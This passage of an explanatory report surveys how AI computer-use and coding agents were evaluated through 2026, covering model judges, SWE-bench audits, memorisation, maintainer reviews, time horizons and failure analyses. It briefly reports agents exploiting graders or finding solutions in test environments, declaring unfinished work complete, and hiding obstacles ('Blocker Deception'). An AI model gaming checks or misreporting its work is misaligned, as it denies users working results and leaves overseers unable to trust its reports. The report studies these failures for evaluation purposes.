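Most of the failures were genuine. The most common kind, 36 of the 122 genuine failures, was an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

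### Can a language model judge the work?

Writing a script to check each task is laborious, so developers increasingly have a language model read the record of an attempt and decide whether it succeeded. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these judges are.

Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. One instruction might be to claim for a hotel bill, and the other to claim for the same bill without the minibar. Each recording is a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other, so swapping the instructions produces failures that look like finished work. In one 115-step example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, colouring it and exporting the file.

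After review, the researchers counted 523 successes and 850 failures. They tested the strongest judges mainly on the 528 cases that were hardest for three other models. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

The last column below shows what each judge would report for an agent that really succeeds half the time, if it made errors at these rates:

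| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reported score for a 50% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 51% |

Two judges with similar balanced accuracy could report scores 25 points apart for the same agent. Opus 4.7 reports the score closest to the agent's true score only because its false passes and false failures nearly cancel out. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, where failures such as a crash or an unfinished form are easier to spot than the near-misses in this test. On the easier cases, all three judges had a balanced accuracy above 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

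The judges had particular trouble spotting unwanted side effects. In one recording, somebody finished the requested work in a project-management program but posted the update to a channel that the whole company reads. Opus 4.7 accepted the attempt, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. OSWorld 2.0 is less prone to such errors than a test that relies entirely on a model's judgment, because its judge answers only narrow yes-or-no questions.

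### Is computer use solved?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) cites a score of 20.6% for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 and a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Steelman Labs found agents so unreliable, slow and expensive that doing the work oneself was easier. It attributed the high scores on older tests to tidy, mostly static environments. It also argued that agents avoid the interface when they can, and that building larger models and using more tokens was a dead end.

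The education consultant Furze (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, published on 6 September. After using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Furze judged that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". The evidence was a few simple examples, mostly jobs the agents did while Furze was producing the article.

The figures Steelman Labs cited were soon out of date. Fable 5.1 had doubled the OSWorld 2.0 result by September, though on modified tasks. OpenAI reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam for GPT-6 Astra, and Snorkel lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on a newer version of that test. New general-purpose models from the big labs produced these gains, which is evidence against the claim of a dead end.

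The claim that agents avoid the graphical interface has more support. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. Avoiding the interface is a weakness only when a task requires it. Agents' Last Exam also provides limited evidence about screen use, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

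Agents can fairly be said to have solved short, clearly specified jobs in common programs, but not the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0. The highest published result leaves more than half of those workflows incomplete, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists the test as not saturated, meaning that it still has room to measure improvement. An agent will usually enter a single receipt correctly, but an employee who hands over a whole ExpenseFlow claim is more likely to get back a form that is mostly right and have to find the mistake.

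## How are coding agents tested, and what does a passing score show?

Tests of coding agents resemble the desktop tests. The agent gets a real codebase and a request, it edits the code, and a program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. A pass shows that the code does what those tests check, which may not be enough for the people who maintain it. Maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI fixes they reviewed.

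### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

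In a SWE-bench task, the model gets the old code and the bug report, and hidden tests grade its patch, as in the training tasks that developers build from fixed bugs. If the comma bug in the expenses program were a SWE-bench task, the hotel-bill test would have to pass, and older tests such as the one for the German lunch would have to keep passing. The model fails the task if any of these tests fails.

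The real tasks are set in much larger programs, averaging 438,000 lines of code, although the human fixes changed only 33 lines on average. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the bugs. A search program picked some files and the model wrote its patch in one go, so it was not working as an agent. At one typical setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 still fixed only 4.8%.

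The tests can be limited. In 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the bug is gone, and the rest check that nothing else broke. The incomplete fix in the expenses example would pass.

### Why OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, then dropped it

Some tasks had the opposite problem, with tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a bug report about a setting that the program ignored. The hidden test required a warning with one exact wording, which the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

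OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each task. If any reviewer found a serious fault, OpenAI discarded the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new test, compared with 16% on the original. Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

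By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up just six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features missing from the task description.

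That comes to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% in the bare-shell runs by Belcak and colleagues, so it must have passed at least four of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed well, but OpenAI's audit suggests that models remember the answers.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of Django, the program with the bug. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

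Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing models' results on bugs from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But by the time OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks had been public for more than two years.

### The tests that replaced it

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including business software. Some could take a professional hours or days to solve. Deng and Da keep part of the collection private to limit memorisation. Widely used models scored below 45% when the test came out.

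OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit using AI agents and a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

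If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 of those 80.3 points, so at least one pass in eight came from a broken task. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in one widely available setup, agents could find the solutions from inside the test environment. The center has released a repaired copy.

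Terminal-Bench covers command-line work beyond bug fixing. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. One task in the current version, 4.0, is to build a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The replacement has to give the same results and run at least 5,000 times faster. This is closer to writing a new program than to repairing an old one, but the prompt specifies almost everything, including how the grader measures speed.

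Terminal-Bench has needed repeated repairs. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that had become too easy and two whose solutions were public. It also raised the limits on time and computing power. Snorkel AI explains that agents had been failing some tasks because the earlier limits were too low.

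DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to avoid memorised answers. The tasks span 91 repositories and five programming languages. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* reproduces the makers' description. Prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but solutions need 5.5 times as much code. Hand-written tests check what the software does, so a correct solution should not fail because of an unexpected function name. Every model on DeepSWE's own leaderboard runs in the same simple harness.

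### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Even a better-written test measures only how the code behaves. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether they can understand and change the code later.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

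They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. Their verdicts evidently depend partly on taste, or on standards that have changed since the merge. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, compared with 35 points before it.

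Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches for poor quality, and its acceptance rate was barely higher.

The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, although METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model dates from September 2025, and it improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The gap could be much smaller for current models, but this can't be determined from METR's figures.

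Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a benchmark around this criticism. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also set "blocker" criteria, which a patch must meet for them to accept it. A patch that fails any of these criteria scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for quality. A FrontierCode score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the patches were fit to merge.

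| What a maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to different function names or error messages |
| Do the agent's own tests catch the bug? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch stick to the request? | Limits on the files it touches and the lines it changes |
| Does it break the build or the style rules? | The project's own automatic checks |
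| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | A language model applies the maintainer's written criteria |

In one task, for example, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. A test of the program's current output can't detect this problem, which the maintainer made a blocker.

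Opus 4.8 had the highest score at launch in June, with 34.3% on FrontierCode Main, the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. Version 1.1 also gives a zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both.

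FrontierCode also has weaknesses. A language model makes some of the judgements. The tasks are private, which protects them from memorisation but stops outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition is also ranking its own model, SWE-2, against competitors' models. There is no sign that it changed the benchmark to favour SWE-2, since the model fell from third to sixth in the new version among the eight that Cognition compared.

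### Scores in late 2026

The scores below come from OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and Cognition's October results. A dash means none of the three gives a score.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
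| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% | – |
| SWE-2 | 27.3% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.5% | 68.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% | – |

DeepSWE scores no longer distinguish these models. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so a single run at about 74% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in that column. Gemini 3.8 Flash ties with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but scores a third as high as Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Someone who saw only the DeepSWE results would conclude that a cheap model had caught up.

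The move to FrontierCode 2.0 had a similar effect. Opus 5.5 and Astra each lost about ten points, while SWE-2 and Kimi K3 lost about 26. Weaker models seem to have more trouble with what the prompt doesn't state, but the new tasks are also bigger, and Cognition's results don't separate the two causes.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Lee combined several coding tests for Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Astra scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. When scores are this close, which model comes out ahead depends largely on which tests are included.

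Less evidence is available for the newest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a very hard test of 11 technical and professional fields, but judge it bad at software engineering. They also call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, which is hard to reconcile with a top score of 57.9% in September unless the autumn's models did much better.

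Three smaller tests cover longer or less familiar work:

- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, on which an average attempt uses 27 million tokens. In June, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the grader or the environment.
- Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, so one task more or less would move that score by up to ten points.
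- FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, removes the key code from the software behind 48 computer science papers and asks agents to write something better than the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon on 26 and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

On FrontierCS 2, Gemini 4 Argon beat the researchers' code on almost as many tasks as Opus 5.5, but it scored 26.3% to Opus's 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0. One plausible reason is that FrontierCS 2 sets a measurable target, while FrontierCode 2.0 leaves the agent to work out much of what the maintainer wants. The FrontierCS 2 comparison covers only 48 tasks, though, so a two-task gap doesn't show that the models are equally good at work with a measurable target.

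### How much of a score belongs to the model?

A benchmark always tests a model together with its harness. In 2024, GPT-4 fixed 2.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with an early harness that only retrieved files, and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI therefore lists Terminal-Bench results by both model and harness.

Even a paragraph of instructions might affect a model's score. For FrontierCode, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing utilities, and avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. It also told the model that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". These instructions seem to summarize the marking scheme. OpenAI says that it didn't tune the wording for the test and that Codex gives the model similar instructions. The score may therefore be a fair guide to how Astra performs in Codex, but a less fair comparison with a model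 that got no such instructions.

Spending affects scores too. OpenAI's table gives each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, which may not be the level a customer pays for. A cheaper model can nearly match an expensive one on one test and do much worse on another. SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 for 64% less money, but scored half as high as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

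### What the tests leave out

Real requests are often unclear, and programmers deal with this by asking questions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro points out that the original issues grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, which the benchmark leaves out. FrontierCode does better by rewarding sensible inferences, but sometimes the agent should ask. If the developer of the expenses program hasn't decided whether "1.240" on a receipt with no currency sign means £1.24 or £1,240, the agent can't find the answer by reading the code.

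Most of these tests also end when the agent submits its patch, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. FrontierCode's maintainers try to predict which shortcuts will cause trouble later. A more direct test would give an agent six months of requests for the same program and check whether the later ones took longer or broke more. Carlini's compiler is some evidence that later requests would break more for an early 2026 model, since new features kept breaking old ones towards the end.

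Looking after a running system involves work that a patch doesn't cover. OpenAI has an internal test of one part of this work, database migrations, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. Once the comma bug is fixed, new hotel bills will be right, but the database will still contain old claims for £1.24, and the company may already have paid some of them. Somebody has to find those claims, work out who is owed money and tell the finance department, but the hidden tests would pass even if nobody did this.

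## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and how is reliability measured?

An agent has many chances to make a mistake on a long task, and one uncorrected mistake can fail the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 steps and 4% for 318, the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made on a workflow in OSWorld 2.0. To have an even chance of completing 318 steps, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, or average at most one mistake in roughly 460 steps.

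### When mistakes add up

This calculation treats errors as independent and permanent, and for real agents they are neither. An agent that clicks beside the Amount box can see in the next screenshot that the box is still empty, and click again. If the agent with 99% accuracy repairs some of its mistakes, its chances improve quickly:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Completes 100 steps | Completes 318 steps |
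|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 4% |
| Half | 61% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 73% |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten does as much good as making a tenth as many.

One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads the hotel bill at step 10 will put the wrong amount into the total and then into the form. Failures also cluster in certain tasks. When Opus 4.7 could send only one action at a time, it completed 13.9% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. The formula converts that into 99.4% accuracy per step, but the agent would probably complete some workflows on most attempts and others on none, so the average doesn't describe either group.

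### METR's time horizon

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 191 turns per OSWorld 2.0 task when it sent one action per turn, and 103 when it could send several. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran agents on the same ones, and fitted a curve to each model's passes and failures:

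P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Horizons are measured in human time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

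Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In February 2026, METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to make such a model fail regularly. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and a test with the same tasks would measure their horizons even less precisely.

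### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length h, as a radioactive substance decays:

P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

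Errors compound here too, but per minute instead of per step. Solving for t gives t = h × ln(P) ÷ ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability P. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times it. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over four minutes.

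Ord found the model broadly compatible with the 2025 data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 is close to the predicted 0.32, given the uncertainty. The fit looks worse for Opus 4.5, whose ratio is 0.09. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and METR estimated 27. But if Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, the ratio would be 0.25, so this result alone doesn't refute the model.

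A mixture of tasks could also explain a low ratio. An agent might have a constant risk of failure within each task, as in Ord's model, but a much higher risk in some tasks than in others. It would fail many of the risky tasks even when they are short, and complete many of the safe ones even when they are long. As tasks get longer, its overall success rate would therefore fall quickly at first and then flatten out.

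The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, drawn through its 50% and 80% estimates and extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, so a company that needs 99% reliability on expense claims would have to test the agent on a few hundred of them.

Time horizons also carry over only partly from software to computer use. Yuan and colleagues called an OSWorld 2.0 workflow hard for agents if five models had an average partial score below 30% on it. Length matters, since 76% of workflows that take a person more than two hours were hard. But 44% of those that take less than half an hour were hard too, and only 11% were easy. The finding about short workflows is tentative, because these percentages suggest there were only nine of them. It is plausible,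 though, because a person can easily close a moving pop-up or check an edited picture, and an agent working from occasional screenshots often can't. Results on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, also fit time horizons poorly.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An employee who hands over the same expense claim every month needs to know how consistently the agent gets that claim right. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts at one task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For an agent with a success rate of p and independent attempts:

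pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that files the claim correctly 90% of the time is almost certain to get it right at least once in twelve months (pass@k), but has only a 28% chance of getting it right every month (pass^k). Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the good attempt, such as a thorough set of tests for a bug fix. Pass^k is better when every attempt matters. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k.

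A benchmark's average score isn't enough to calculate its average pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Suppose an agent always files hotel claims correctly and gets mileage claims right half the time. With equal numbers of each, its average success rate is 75%, and its average pass^4 is (1⁴ + 0.5⁴) ÷ 2, or 53%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, which would be correct only if the agent had a 75% chance on both kinds of claim. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and never on the rest has an average pass^4 of 75%. That agent is easier to work with, because employees can learn which tasks to do themselves.

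Current agents are somewhere between these extremes. In its study of office tasks, Artificial Analysis looked at repeated attempts by four models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Between 29% and 54% of each model's losses were on items it got wrong every time, and Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much. The other 46–71% of losses were on items the model got right at least once, but a retry recovers those points only if someone can tell which attempt was correct.

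### Five kinds of failure in OSWorld 2.0

Success rates don't show what went wrong. Yuan and colleagues read through the agents' trajectories and found that agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. Their failures fell into five groups:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent misses information or doesn't ask for it | It submits an incomplete application for a visa document instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence |
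| The screen changes before the agent acts | It clicks where a moving pop-up's close button used to be |
| The agent lacks specialist knowledge | It turns an engineering drawing into a convincing 3D model of a bracket with the wrong geometry |
| The agent doesn't check its work or correct known errors | It reads the rules for an expenses claim, compares the bank charges, and submits a form with wrong fields |
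| The agent forgets what it found earlier | It loses the exact reimbursement details while moving between programs |

A single workflow can involve several of these problems. In one, the agent records approved purchases in a workbook while team-chat messages arrive. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval. Yuan and colleagues also noticed that once an agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often didn't redo the work in light of later evidence.

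Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the agents' activity for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Across the models, finding things on the screen took 15.5% of activity and checking results took 9.8%. The small share for recovery and repair looks like a problem because the agents left most workflows incomplete, and their final results contained many errors that they could have fixed. A small share alone wouldn't show this, since an agent that makes few mistakes has little to fix and many fixes take one step.

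### ChainWorld: several short tasks in a row

OSWorld 2.0's workflows differ from the original OSWorld tasks in both length and difficulty. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of length and difficulty by joining existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four. The tasks in each chain could be done in sequence on the same desktop without one destroying files or settings another needed. Each agent got either the whole list at once or one task at a time, with 75 steps per task in both cases.

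GPT-5.5 did best, completing 15% of the chains when it got the whole list and 31% when it got the tasks one at a time. Opus 4.7 went from 11% to 17% and Kimi 2.5 from 5% to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 2–3% either way. Each figure comes from a single run.

Much of the failure on chains of tasks comes from compounding. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks when it received them one at a time. At that rate, it would complete all of three independent tasks 25% of the time (0.63³), not far from the 31% it achieved on chains of mixed length. But 63% is low for OSWorld tasks. Yuan and colleagues give scores of 79–83% for the leading agents of the time on the original benchmark. The difference suggests that agents do worse on a task when it is part of a chain, though the chains used only about half of the OSWorld tasks and the test conditions differed.

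A language model sorted 320 of the failed runs by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Whole list at once | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of result, wrong detail | 72% | 47% |
| Several tasks started, none finished | 7% | 22% |
| Stuck on an early task | 8% | 12% |
| Almost no work on later tasks | 1% | 15% |
| Writing scripts or probing instead of producing the result | 6% | 1% |
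| Technical fault | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 2% | 0% |

Wrong details were the most common cause in both cases. Some of these results may have been acceptable, because ChainWorld relies on OSWorld's checkers, which sometimes reject good work. A single wrong rejection fails the whole chain.

Giving an agent one task at a time may help users less than the results suggest, because the two set-ups also grade the work at different times. An agent given the whole list has to keep every result intact until the end. When the tasks arrive separately, the checker grades each one as soon as it is finished, so the agent can later spoil that result without losing credit for it.

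### When an agent reports that it has finished

In the "almost no work on later tasks" failures, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. Agents also often declare a task done after doing most, but not all, of the work. In Artificial Analysis's study, agents lost points on 400 finished attempts, and in 349 of them (87%) they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

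Many of those agents probably had no sign that anything was wrong. In Artificial Analysis's audit of seven models, misread values accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. An agent that has read £1,240 as £1,249 will treat its total as correct, and asking it whether it is sure is unlikely to help unless it looks at the receipt again.

It is more serious when an agent hits an obstacle and doesn't report it. For example, the agent might be unable to open one of the receipts, file the claim without it and say the claim is complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, so developers who use the models in another harness may see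 more of them.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve agents' work. At launch, outside testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks complete too early, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI believes that some of these testers had tried the models before its last improvements.

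### Do checks, critics and questions help?

A harness can catch some mistakes without relying on the agent's own account of its work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Huawei's openJiuwen team, November 2026) describes a harness built to do this. With Claude Opus 5, the harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model.

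The harness adds three things to the usual loop:

- Before the agent acts, a read-only pass of up to 20 model calls checks whether the files and programs that the task needs exist and whether the task is possible. It also loads notes about the software.
- During the task, the harness repeats the main facts before every model call and keeps only the last three screenshots. It counts what the screen doesn't show, such as unsaved edits and remaining steps. If the same action fails in the same way three times, it advises the agent to try something else, and after six failures it refuses the action.
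- After each click or keystroke aimed at a window, the harness reports whether the input was delivered and returns a new picture of that window. It sends nothing if it can't bring the right window to the front. The agent can also read a saved file from disk instead of judging it from the screen.

The team then removed one part at a time and reran the agent on the groups of tasks where it expected that part to matter:

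| Part removed | Tasks | Full harness | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before acting | 50 | 100% | 94.0% |
| Reminders and counts, with only the last screenshot kept | 93 | 89.5% | 82.9% |
| Reminders and counts, with every screenshot kept | 93 | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Checks after acting | 49 | 100% | 95.9% |

The evidence is strongest for the reminders and counts, because removing them lowered the score by 5–7 points in two separate runs. The other two drops amount to three tasks and two tasks. The full harness had a perfect score on those groups, so a rerun could only match it or do worse, even with nothing removed. Removing the checks after each action lowered the score by two points, but the team reports that it could not trace this loss to a missing check. The mechanism is sensible, but the experiment doesn't establish that checking after every action helps.

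The ten-point lead over Anthropic's agent has other possible explanations too. The 100-step limit on the openJiuwen agent covers only clicks, typing and similar actions, so it can look at the screen, read files and run commands without using steps. Anthropic's entry is in a different category of the leaderboard, and its limit may be stricter. Some of the gain also comes from knowing conventions. In one task, "the current directory" meant the folder open in the terminal, and the agent used the wrong folder unless it had a note explaining this. Such notes may help less with work unlike the benchmark.

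A separate critic can review the result after the agent has finished. StateAct's final checker added only about four completed OSWorld 2.0 tasks out of 108, because it tended to share the main agent's misreadings. A critic should do better if it works out the total from the original receipts and bank records before it sees the agent's answer, though it then has to repeat part of the work.

A critic can't supply information that isn't on the computer. If the company's rules don't mention minibar charges, the agent has to ask the employee or guess. Six OSWorld 2.0 workflows test whether agents ask. Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 52.0% on them, and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. Opus wasn't better at everything, since GPT-5.5 was ahead on image and layout work. Comparing two models on six workflows doesn't show how much asking affects the score. A direct test would run the same agent on the same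 workflows with and without the option to ask.

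## What oversight do agents need while they work?

An agent can do serious harm while trying to do what its user asked. It may delete data it mistakes for clutter, publish a password along with the finished work, or use an account that nobody meant it to use. Telling it to be careful doesn't reliably prevent this. The people who run an agent also have to limit what it can reach, approve the few steps that are hard to undo, and check its actions in a way that doesn't depend on the agent.

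### Side effects of ordinary work

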